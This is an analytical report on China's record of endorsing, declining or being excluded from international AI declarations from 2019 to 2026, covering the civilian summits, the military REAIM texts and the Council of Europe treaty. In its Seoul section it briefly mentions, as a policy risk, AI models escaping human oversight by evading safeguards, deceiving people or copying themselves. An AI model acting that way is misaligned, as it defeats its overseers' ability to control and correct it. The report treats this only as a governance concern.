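# Which international AI declarations China has signed and which it has declined

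## What counts as signing or declining an AI declaration

Governments have issued joint texts on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2019, and more often since 2023, including statements of principle, summit declarations, United Nations resolutions and one treaty. Most are non-binding, meaning they create no duties under international law. China has endorsed some and declined others. In November 2023 it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a British-hosted statement on the risks of the most capable AI models. In September 2024 it declined the Blueprint for Action, a text on military AI from a summit in Seoul. In February 2025 it endorsed the statement of the Paris AI summit, which the United States declined.

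None of these three texts is binding, so legal obligation cannot explain why Beijing accepted two of them and stayed out of the other. Obvious possible explanations include the difference between civilian and military subject matter, the choice of host, the wording of particular clauses and the other countries endorsing each text. Weighing them first requires a clearer record, because press reports use "signed" for anything from signing a treaty to staying silent while a chair declares consensus. Reports that a country "did not sign" often cover countries that nobody asked. Here "endorse" means putting a state's name to a non-binding text, and "decline" applies only where the text was open to China and China stayed out.

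### How governments write a summit text

The host government usually writes the first draft and circulates it before the summit. Delegations suggest deletions and new wording, and the host revises the text. The host then asks each government whether it agrees to be listed as a signatory. There is normally no vote, and a government that dislikes the final text can stay off the list but cannot block publication.

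Hosts therefore accept looser wording to get more signatories. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study from a Berlin think tank, gives the best account of this. It describes how negotiators of the Council of Europe's AI treaty repeatedly chose a looser text in the hope of more signatories. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened the treaty for signature in September 2024. American officials made clear from the start that they could accept binding rules on public bodies' use of AI but not on private companies. The final text lets each state decide how to deal with companies. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's main obligations to private actors, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". A government can win this sort of flexibility while the text is being drafted, but if it first sees the text at the end, it can only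 accept or decline it.

Some governments need more time to clear a text, and hosts add them to the list of signatories later. Ten governments signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains in San Francisco in November 2026, and Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would probably follow within days. The Council of Europe treaty had ten signatories on its opening day and, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, twenty-one by the middle of June 2026. Any count of signatories therefore needs a date, and if a report on the evening of a summit says that China has not signed the declaration, that report is provisional.

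### Forms of support

Joining a consensus is the weakest form of support. A text passes if no state objects when the chair asks, so a state only has to stay silent, and it can still state its disagreements afterwards. China supported the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence this way in November 2021, when the member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted it for the whole membership. China also joined the consensus on the G20 AI Principles in June 2019. These drew on principles adopted a month earlier by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does not include China.

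Officials in a country's capital must decide to endorse a declaration, and the host then publishes the country's name. Because a government can easily stay off the list, endorsing a declaration is better evidence of what it will accept than not objecting when a text is adopted by consensus.

When a state votes for a UN General Assembly resolution, its vote is permanently recorded alongside those of states that opposed it or abstained. The resolution is only a recommendation. Co-sponsoring is a stronger endorsement than a vote, because the government is listed as one of the states proposing the resolution and cannot easily claim later that it merely went along with others.

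A state normally joins a treaty by signing it and later ratifying it, after whatever approval its own law requires. The full duties apply only to states that have ratified, and only once the treaty is in force. The Council of Europe convention, the world's first binding AI treaty, is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database lists only one, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The United States signed the convention on 5 September 2024 but has not ratified it.

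Ratification would still require more of a government than any summit declaration does. Under the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), each party must report on its measures within two years and periodically after that, and must set up or designate an independent body to oversee compliance. The only reservation a party may make is one designed for federal states.

This ranking measures formal commitment, so it can mislead if read as a ranking of how much each text demands. A government may co-sponsor a resolution that contains little and decline to endorse a declaration because of one strongly worded sentence. The wording of each text therefore matters as well as whether a government backed it.

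### Forms of absence

China declined the Blueprint for Action in the strict sense, because it took part in the summit and could have endorsed the text but is not on the list of countries that did. Abstaining is different and is possible only in a recorded vote. A state that abstains takes part but votes neither yes nor no, often because it objects to some of the text but does not want to oppose its purpose. Both declining and abstaining are some evidence of China's preferences.

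The other two kinds of absence reveal much less, and people often mistake them for refusals. A text is "not offered" when its sponsors choose their partners and China is not among them. The most recent example is the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. It came out of Pax Silica, a US State Department initiative launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to chips and data centres. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), ten governments signed it on 15 November 2026 at a "Founders Retreat" convened by Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs. The signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

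The declaration does not mention China, but its signatories promised to coordinate against economic coercion and supply disruptions, and to protect technologies that could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes the wider initiative as a coalition of "trusted partners" meant to compete with China. In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" that June. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026), the draft included a warning that joining China's competing framework would probably shut them out of the American-led group. The planned exclusion strongly suggests that the coalition was not open to China itself, though this is an inference that does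 not rest on a list of invitations.

The same declaration shows why absence has to be judged country by country. Pax Silica already had 24 members in June 2026, according to the news agency IANS (*PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations*, 2026), so most of the group did not sign at the retreat. A member missing from the list may have declined or may be late in signing, but neither description fits China.

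Beijing still attacked the declaration. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, a commentary in the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, reports the foreign ministry's response that AI is a common asset of humanity and that nobody should form exclusive blocs around it. A second commentary in the newspaper, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle". These complaints about being shut out are not a refusal to sign, and they don't indicate what China would have done if invited.

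"Not eligible" applies when a forum's rules exclude China, whatever the sponsors of a particular text might want. The Council of Europe convention is the clearest case. Article 30 allows only the organisation's member states, the European Union, and non-member states that took part in the drafting to sign. A note by the Council of Europe's treaty office (2025) lists eleven such non-members, including the United States, Japan, Israel and Argentina, but not China.

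Article 31 provides a second route, by invitation only. Once the convention is in force, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers may invite other states to join if every existing party agrees. The convention has only one of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force, so the committee cannot yet validly invite China. Article 30 does not allow non-member countries to sign if they did not take part in the drafting. Mario Hernández Ramos, then chair of the committee that had drafted the convention, wrote on the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page that they could, but the treaty text governs.

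China could have applied earlier to be an observer on the drafting committee, but its application would have met a cool reception. Fourteen non-member states eventually became observers, and a state could make the request itself. Council of Europe's *Ghana Becomes Second African State to Join CAI as an Observer* (2025) reports that ministers approved Ghana's own request. However, GPPi found that newcomers needed the consent of all member states, and that American officials saw the negotiations as a way for like-minded democracies to agree on how a democratic state should use AI. One of GPPi's interviewees described the treaty as a possible tool in the contest with rivals such as China.

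In a later policy brief, GPPi (2026) lists China with India and Russia among the AI powers that were neither members nor observers and so could not take part in the negotiations. It is unconfirmed whether Beijing asked to join or whether anyone approached it informally. If the convention enters into force and its parties invite China, a refusal would then count as declining.

### Who handles the texts in Beijing

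China's foreign ministry works with different ministries on civilian and military AI texts. It shares the civilian work with the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose vice-minister Wu Zhaohui represented China at Bletchley. On military AI, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles the diplomacy, and the Ministry of National Defence has a say on behalf of the armed forces. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, rather than to the cabinet. A military text therefore probably has to satisfy an institution that has little reason to look closely at a civilian one. It is not public which body makes the final decision on a given text.

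### The record from 2019 to December 2026

The table covers the main texts agreed between governments. It leaves out texts that one government issued alone, accounts of bilateral meetings, and documents that companies signed alongside states. When the General Assembly takes up a subject every year, the table lists only the first vote. "Absent, offer unconfirmed" means that China is not on the list of names and it is unclear whether the text was open to China.

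| Date | Text | Forum | China's act | US act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | OECD | Absent, offer unconfirmed | Joined consensus |
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | G20 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| Nov 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO | Joined consensus | Not eligible |
| Feb 2023 | Call to Action on military AI | REAIM summit, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
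| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Nov 2023 | Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | US-led | Declined | Endorsed |
| Dec 2023 | Resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons | UN General Assembly | Abstained | Voted yes |
| Mar 2024 | Resolution 78/265 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | UN General Assembly | Co-sponsored | Put forward |
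| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | AI Seoul Summit, leaders' session | Absent, offer unconfirmed | Endorsed |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | AI Seoul Summit, ministers' session | Absent, offer unconfirmed | Endorsed |
| July 2024 | Resolution 78/311 on AI capacity-building | UN General Assembly | Put forward | Joined consensus; co-sponsorship unconfirmed |
| Sept 2024 | Framework Convention on AI | Council of Europe | Not eligible | Signed, not ratified |
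| Sept 2024 | Blueprint for Action | REAIM summit, Seoul | Declined | Endorsed |
| Sept 2024 | Global Digital Compact | UN General Assembly | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| Dec 2024 | Resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain | UN General Assembly | Voted yes | Voted yes |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | AI Action Summit, Paris | Endorsed | Declined |
| Dec 2025 | Pax Silica Declaration | US-led | Not offered | Endorsed |
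| Feb 2026 | A Coruña outcome text | REAIM summit, A Coruña | Declined | Declined |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| June 2026 | AI Opportunity Statement | US-led | Absent, offer unconfirmed | Endorsed |
| Nov 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | Pax Silica | Not offered | Endorsed |

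## The civilian AI summits: Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Britain began a series of international AI summits in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. All four produced texts on civilian AI. A note at the top of the Paris text, in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), restricts it to "civil applications and use of AI only", in line with the earlier summits. In November 2026 France collected signatures for the Paris Call, a text on the safety of advanced models that is not part of the summit series.

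China endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts. It did not endorse the Seoul texts or the Paris Call, but not all of these absences were refusals. The texts also differ a good deal in what a government takes on by endorsing them, and their verbs are the best guide to this. Governments make a promise, however loose, when they "resolve" or "commit" to do something, but usually not when they "recognise" or "welcome" something.

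### Bletchley, November 2023

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, mainly covers "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day, as well as narrower systems that could do similar harm. The governments acknowledged that such models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They traced the danger to deliberate misuse and problems of control, and admitted that nobody fully understands what the models can do.

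Some reports overstated that sentence. According to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), for example, the governments all agreed that AI is a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity. China accepted that catastrophic harm is possible and that understanding it is urgent, but the declaration contains no claim about humanity as a whole and no estimate of how likely the harm is.

The promises are much weaker than the diagnosis. The governments "resolve" to do something in four places:

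- to work together on AI through existing international forums and other initiatives
- to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, and to act on those risks "as appropriate"
- to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety
- to keep up a global dialogue

The qualifiers "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in a fairly short text. The governments' agenda also includes building risk-based policies at home, though they accept that their approaches may differ with national circumstances. Nobody has to report on progress, and the only date given is 2024, when the governments hope to meet again.

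The declaration's firmest language concerns companies. The governments affirmed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through testing. The declaration doesn't set out a procedure for submitting models or name a body to receive them, so CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from a Washington think tank, overstates this passage when it describes it as a call on developers to submit their models for testing. A government could meet every commitment in the declaration by funding some safety research, writing some policy of its own and attending the next meeting.

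Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union endorsed the declaration at the summit, and New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. The British page lists only the countries "represented", with no separate list of signatories, so attending in effect meant endorsing. A government that attended but disliked the text would have had to ask to be left off the list, and its absence would have been conspicuous. China's name there is therefore slightly weaker evidence of enthusiasm than its name on a list that governments had to opt into.

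Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science, told the opening session that countries of every size have an equal right to develop and use AI. He also called for knowledge sharing and open-source access to the technology. The declaration contains nothing as direct on either point, although the governments welcomed help for developing countries in building their own AI capacity.

The Japan Times (2023) reported that Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants on the summit's second day, and that China was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. British officials would not explain why. China's science ministry then announced that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting that day. Both accounts can be true, because technology ministers met separately while Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met a small group of leaders and company heads. Wu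 was most likely at the ministers' meeting.

The leaders' group produced a separate chair's statement on testing AI models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the European Union and ten countries as backing it: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China's absence from the statement does not show that it rejected safety testing, since Britain seems to have limited the session to governments it considered like-minded.

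### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration and an annex on the first day, and ministers agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement on the second. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects the governments' texts. People who write that China did not sign "the Seoul declaration" may mean either the leaders' or the ministers' agreement. The May summit is also easy to confuse with the military AI summit that Seoul hosted that September, where China opted out of the Blueprint for Action, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024).

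#### The leaders' declaration

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired the leaders' session, which was virtual. *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration* (Yang, 2024), a China Daily report, lists the declaration's backers, which are the same ten countries and the European Union that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley six months earlier.

That overlap suggests a fixed group, and CSIS confirms that the organisers reused the Bletchley invitation list and invited China only to the ministerial meeting. On this account, China was not offered the Seoul Declaration, so its absence from the signatories does not show what Beijing would accept. The hosts did not publish the invitations.

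The declaration commits the governments behind it to little. The leaders affirmed their commitment to cooperation and dialogue. They also welcomed the annex, a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, partly through the new AI safety institutes (public bodies that study and test advanced models). One clause would have been harder for Beijing to accept than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. In the UK government's official copy, the leaders call for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". The Bletchley Declaration mentions human rights but not democratic values.

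#### The ministers' statement

China attended the ministers' sessions in Seoul. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024) lists China among the main participants on 22 May but not among the governments that adopted the statement. *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), by the regulatory news service MLex, also reports that China attended the meetings but did not join the agreements. Neither source names the Chinese delegate or reports what the delegate said.

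China did not sign the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which opens with a list of 27 countries and the European Union that does not include China. One report, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024*, contradicts this. According to that report, Chinese representatives attended the ministerial session and a parallel forum and signed "ministerial and business statements" there.

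Whether China declined the Seoul ministerial statement depends on whether the hosts offered it. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists twenty participating governments, and all of them except China endorsed the statement. Another eight countries, including Chile, Kenya and Mexico, endorsed it without being on the list of participants.

The comparison with Bletchley gives the same result. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley declaration, only Brazil, China and Ireland are missing from the Seoul statement, and of those three only China is on the list of participants. The hosts were offering the statement to countries that did not participate, so it would have been strange to withhold it from China. China very probably declined, though this is an inference from the lists and the hosts did not announce it.

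The statement is also more demanding than the Bletchley Declaration. The ministers recognised that it is their governments' role to set up frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models in their own jurisdictions. They also recognised a growing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of models developed there that could pose severe risks. "External" here means outside the company, and the text does not require a foreign evaluator.

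The ministers then gave examples of possible severe risks. One is a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons. Another is a model able or inclined to escape human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The Bletchley Declaration refers to misuse and control only in general terms.

The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the threshold at which a model's risk would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They also planned to share evaluation datasets and help set guidelines for safety testing through their safety institutes or similar bodies.

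The ministers in Seoul set no thresholds. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* makes the outcome sound more settled than it was. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* is closer to the text, describing an agreement to develop proposals over the coming months.

These plans affected some countries more than others. In 2024 nearly all countries had no frontier developers, so promoting outside evaluation of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions" required nothing of them. China had several such developers. By endorsing the statement, Beijing would have publicly accepted that outsiders should evaluate its leading companies' models, and joined a process to define dangerous capabilities alongside the United States. The Bletchley Declaration had no comparable language about governments promoting outside evaluation.

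#### The companies' commitments

Sixteen companies, including the Beijing large language model developer Zhipu AI, made separate promises at the summit, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks and to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Tencent, the only Chinese company on the British list of participants, did not make these commitments.

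Zhipu did not sign for the Chinese government, and a company can promise things that a foreign ministry would avoid. Still, Zhipu is a prominent Chinese developer, and it accepted a firmer version of the threshold idea in the same week that its government stayed out of a softer one. Whatever Beijing's reasons for staying off the ministerial list, it did not stop a Chinese company from working with thresholds.

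### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. It produced the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The change from "safety" to "action" in the summit's name was deliberate, and French officials had told CSIS the year before that safety would be only one of five topics.

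The statement mainly lists shared priorities, including AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, trustworthy and environmentally sustainable. Other priorities concern avoiding market concentration and the future of work. According to the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the governments have "launched concrete actions to advance the public interest" and to narrow digital divides. Much of the concrete work was in separate projects that signatories could choose whether to support. For example, the head of the International Energy Agency announced at the summit an observatory to track how much electricity AI uses.

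The Paris declaration says little about safety. The governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and said they would keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information. In *Paris AI Summit summary*, Ali Knott, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, finds nothing concrete on AI risks and no reference to the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. The declaration also omits the severe-risk thresholds, on which ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals by the Paris summit. Knott quotes the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark, who complained that the declaration "completely ignores" the consensus on risk from Bletchley.

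China endorsed it. Vice-premier Zhang Guoqing attended as Xi Jinping's special representative, ranking well above the vice-ministerial level of China's delegation at Bletchley. He told the summit that China was willing to work with other countries to develop AI, keep it secure and share the benefits.

The number of signatories varies with the date and method of counting. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gives 58 countries at the close, including China. The sustainability website Climate Action gives 63 signatories: 61 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64, also including China. The growth is consistent with the usual pattern of governments joining after the event.

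Governments had at least some time to study the text. According to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025), the member states began a written vote on endorsing the statement on 5 February and unanimously approved it on the evening of the 6th, four days before the summit opened. China presumably saw a draft around then or earlier, so its signature and the refusals were probably all considered decisions.

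The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the Paris statement, for nearly opposite reasons. The United Kingdom wanted a more substantial text. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports the British complaint that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with national security. The United States disliked the summit's overall direction. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could hold the industry back, and described AI as a source of jobs, innovation and security that governments should not restrict.

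Britain's refusal is relevant to interpreting China's record because it shows that a government can reject a declaration for being too weak as well as for being too demanding. The British and American refusals also left China on the same side as France, Germany and Japan, with the United States outside. That was a diplomatic success for Beijing, and it required almost nothing of China because the text contained so few duties.

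### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. China, the United States and the United Kingdom all endorsed its declaration. It was the first summit text since Bletchley that all three endorsed.

Published counts of the endorsements range from 86 to 91, mostly because people counted different things. At the close of the summit, the count was 86 countries, or 88 endorsements including two international organisations. Governments that joined later brought the total to 91, which still includes the two organisations and so is not the number of countries.

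The declaration is broad and undemanding. It covers seven themes, including wider access to AI resources, skills, AI for science, energy efficiency and trustworthy systems. It takes note of various initiatives, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of tools for making systems trustworthy. These are all voluntary, so a government could endorse the declaration and join none of them without breaking a commitment. On security, the declaration emphasises industry-led measures.

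This helps to explain how the United States could endorse the New Delhi declaration a year after refusing to sign in Paris. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the American delegation, told the summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could hold that position and still endorse the declaration because the text did not establish any global governance. China's endorsement is equally weak evidence of its views on global governance. China had long favoured language on access and the needs of developing countries, and it could endorse that language here without conceding anything.

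### The Paris Call, November 2026

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting of governments, AI companies and researchers, held in Paris and by video, that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as launch signatories. Four civil society groups also signed.

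The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to that list, making nine governments, and drops the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. On 30 November Sina Finance (2026) carried a statement by Macron that about 20 countries had joined, without naming them. Neither published list includes China or any Chinese company. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the United States, Google and Meta did not sign at the launch, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

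The text returns to frontier risks that the Paris and New Delhi summits had mostly not addressed, including misuse in cyberattacks and loss of control over models. The signatories commit to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards, with oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation. Since those authorities set or recognise the standards, each government keeps considerable control over how strict they are.

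Only developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to having a way to shut models down even during training and internal use. Only governments commit to offering secure channels for whistleblowers. The wording on incident reporting is weaker, and signatories only see value in strengthening existing arrangements and exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The call sets no shared limits on acceptable risk, and Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it lacks teeth.

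Even the wording was not quite fixed at the launch. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists "verification" among the areas where the signatories want immediate results, and the Dutch copy matches it. The Canadian copy, which carries a note that the statement "is being updated", omits the word. Adding it matters to a government that is wary of inspection.

It is unclear whether China refused, because there is no public evidence that France invited it. A few days before the meeting, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that Macron had invited practitioners, researchers and industry figures, which does not sound like a diplomatic conference open to every state. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), a news agency report, says eight countries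 were represented. The six launch signatories and the United States account for most of them. The remainder is more likely to have come from the three governments that had joined by the next day than from China.

The Canadian page describes the statement as "open to new endorsements" and states no restriction, so Beijing could perhaps join if it asked. But that is not an offer to China, and a few weeks is a short time for a government to approve a text it had no known part in writing. China belongs in the category "absent, offer unconfirmed". A French statement that Paris had approached Beijing, or a Chinese comment on the call, would change that classification.

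Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026) reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning complained about exclusive AI blocs on 16 November in answer to a question about the San Francisco Declaration, so her complaint was not a comment on the call.

### How specific the promises are

The table ranks the Paris Call and one text from each summit by how specific a government's duties are. A text ranks higher if an outsider could check whether a government had kept its promises. The Seoul text is the ministers' statement, because the leaders' declaration contains less and China had no known chance to endorse it.

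| Rank | Text | Most demanding phrase or undertaking | China's act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris Call (2026) | "publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" | Absent, offer unconfirmed |
| 2 | Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | "developing proposals for consideration in advance of the AI Action Summit" | Absent, very probably declined |
| 3 | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | "support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety" | Endorsed |
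| 4 | Paris summit statement (2025) | "launched concrete actions to advance the public interest and to bridge digital divides" | Endorsed |
| 5 | New Delhi Declaration (2026) | Taking note of voluntary initiatives on access, skills and trustworthy AI | Endorsed |

The Paris Call comes first because anyone can see whether a government has published its evaluations, although it doesn't require a set number of them. The Seoul statement has a subject and a deadline, but the ministers described the deadline as an "ambition". Bletchley's research network has no budget, membership or date. The bottom two are close, and the Paris statement ranks higher only because the governments claimed to have started something.

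China endorsed the three least specific texts and is absent from the two most specific. This suggests that specificity affects China's decisions, but the evidence is limited because only one of the two absences, from the Seoul statement, was probably a refusal. The United States does not fit the same pattern, since it endorsed the Seoul statement and refused the much less specific one in Paris.

Besides the precision of its promises, the Seoul statement also differs from Bletchley in saying more about outside evaluation, giving AI safety institutes a larger role and including a process that would have continued between summits. Any of these could have discouraged Beijing from signing. Both texts warn of severe risks from frontier AI, but China had already accepted such a warning at Bletchley, in the word "catastrophic", so the warning alone is unlikely to be why it didn't sign six months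 later.

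## The military AI summits: why the 2024 Seoul Blueprint is the central case

China very probably declined one civilian text, the Seoul ministerial statement of May 2024, but that conclusion rests on comparing lists of countries. There is direct evidence that it declined a military one. China sent a delegation to a summit in Seoul in September 2024 but did not endorse the resulting Blueprint for Action, which was open to every state. Nineteen months earlier, it had endorsed the Call to Action, a text on the same subject from the same series of summits.

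These two texts are the closest China's record comes to a controlled comparison. Both are non-binding and came from summits that middle powers hosted, and the United States endorsed both. They differ mainly in wording, but relations between the governments also changed in the nineteen months between them, so the comparison can't fully isolate the effect of the wording. A third summit, in February 2026, produced Pathways to Action, which China and the United States both declined.

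The summit series is called REAIM, for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. It covers any military use of AI, from logistics and intelligence analysis to choosing targets, so it is broader than the older UN talks on autonomous weapons. The reported number of endorsers varies with the date of the count and, for the first summit, with the source.

| Text | Date of count | Endorsing states | States at the summit |
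|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action | February to March 2023 | 57 to "more than 60" | People from more than 80 countries |
| Blueprint for Action | September 2024 | 61 | More than 90 |
| Blueprint for Action | 2025 | 63 | |
| Pathways to Action | 5 February 2026 | 35 | 85 |
| Pathways to Action | 26 February 2026 | 40 | |
| Pathways to Action | Official list, undated | 45 | |

### The Hague, February 2023

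The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit in the Netherlands on 15 and 16 February 2023. About 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023) put the number of endorsing countries at more than 60. A month later, Just Security's commentary *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gave 57, including China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which had not been invited. Israel was the only attending country that did not sign, according to TechSpot's *Over 60 nations agree address concerns over AI*.

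REAIM's Call to Action (2023) has 25 numbered paragraphs, and in ten of them the endorsers only recognise or acknowledge something, or "see a need" for it. They come closest to a promise when they say they "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when using military AI. They also commit to continuing the dialogue, but they only invite states to develop national strategies for responsible use. One paragraph would reassure ambitious military powers, because in it the endorsers recognise that adopting AI too slowly may put a country at a military disadvantage.

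The Call to Action does not mention nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. It also does not deal specifically with autonomous weapons, and human rights experts criticised this omission at the time. According to the Reuters report *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (Sterling, 2023), they also complained that the text failed to address the risk of AI escalating a conflict. That complaint is only partly fair, because the introduction lists unintended escalation among the world's concerns, although the text proposes no measure against it.

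According to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), the countries on the list "underline the need" to put responsible use of AI higher on the political agenda and to promote initiatives that help. Endorsing this required almost nothing of China. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reports that China recommended working through the UN even as it endorsed the text, so its preference for the UN did not at that point stop it from joining a list compiled outside the UN.

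### The US-led Political Declaration, 2023

The United States launched its own *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) at the Hague summit. IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military* reports that Bonnie Jenkins, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, invited "all states" to join in putting such norms into practice. That invitation included China, which has not endorsed the declaration, so this counts as declining in the strict sense.

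Few other governments endorsed the first version either. The United States revised the text to attract more support, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm arms research institute SIPRI. One of the main changes was to delete a reference to AI in nuclear command and control, because some states thought that endorsing it would legitimise nuclear weapons. The deleted sentence concerned human control over decisions on nuclear use, and the Seoul Blueprint later included a nearly identical sentence.

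The United States relaunched its declaration on responsible military use of AI in November 2023 with the support of 45 countries. Wang described China as "notably absent" in *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China*. Palayer and Bruun counted 58 endorsing states by the end of 2024.

The declaration has ten principles. Its introduction requires military AI to comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, and to operate within a "responsible human chain of command and control". The endorsing states met in Washington in March 2024 and set up three working groups: one on testing and safeguards, one on the training and documentation that accountability requires, and one on oversight by senior officials. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that this process stopped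 after the change of US administration in 2025.

China's refusal here is harder to interpret than its refusal in Seoul. The American government wrote the declaration, chose when to revise it and ran the meetings, so Beijing might have stayed out regardless of the text. The version that 45 countries joined had no nuclear clause, so leaving one out was not enough to get China's endorsement.

### Seoul, September 2024

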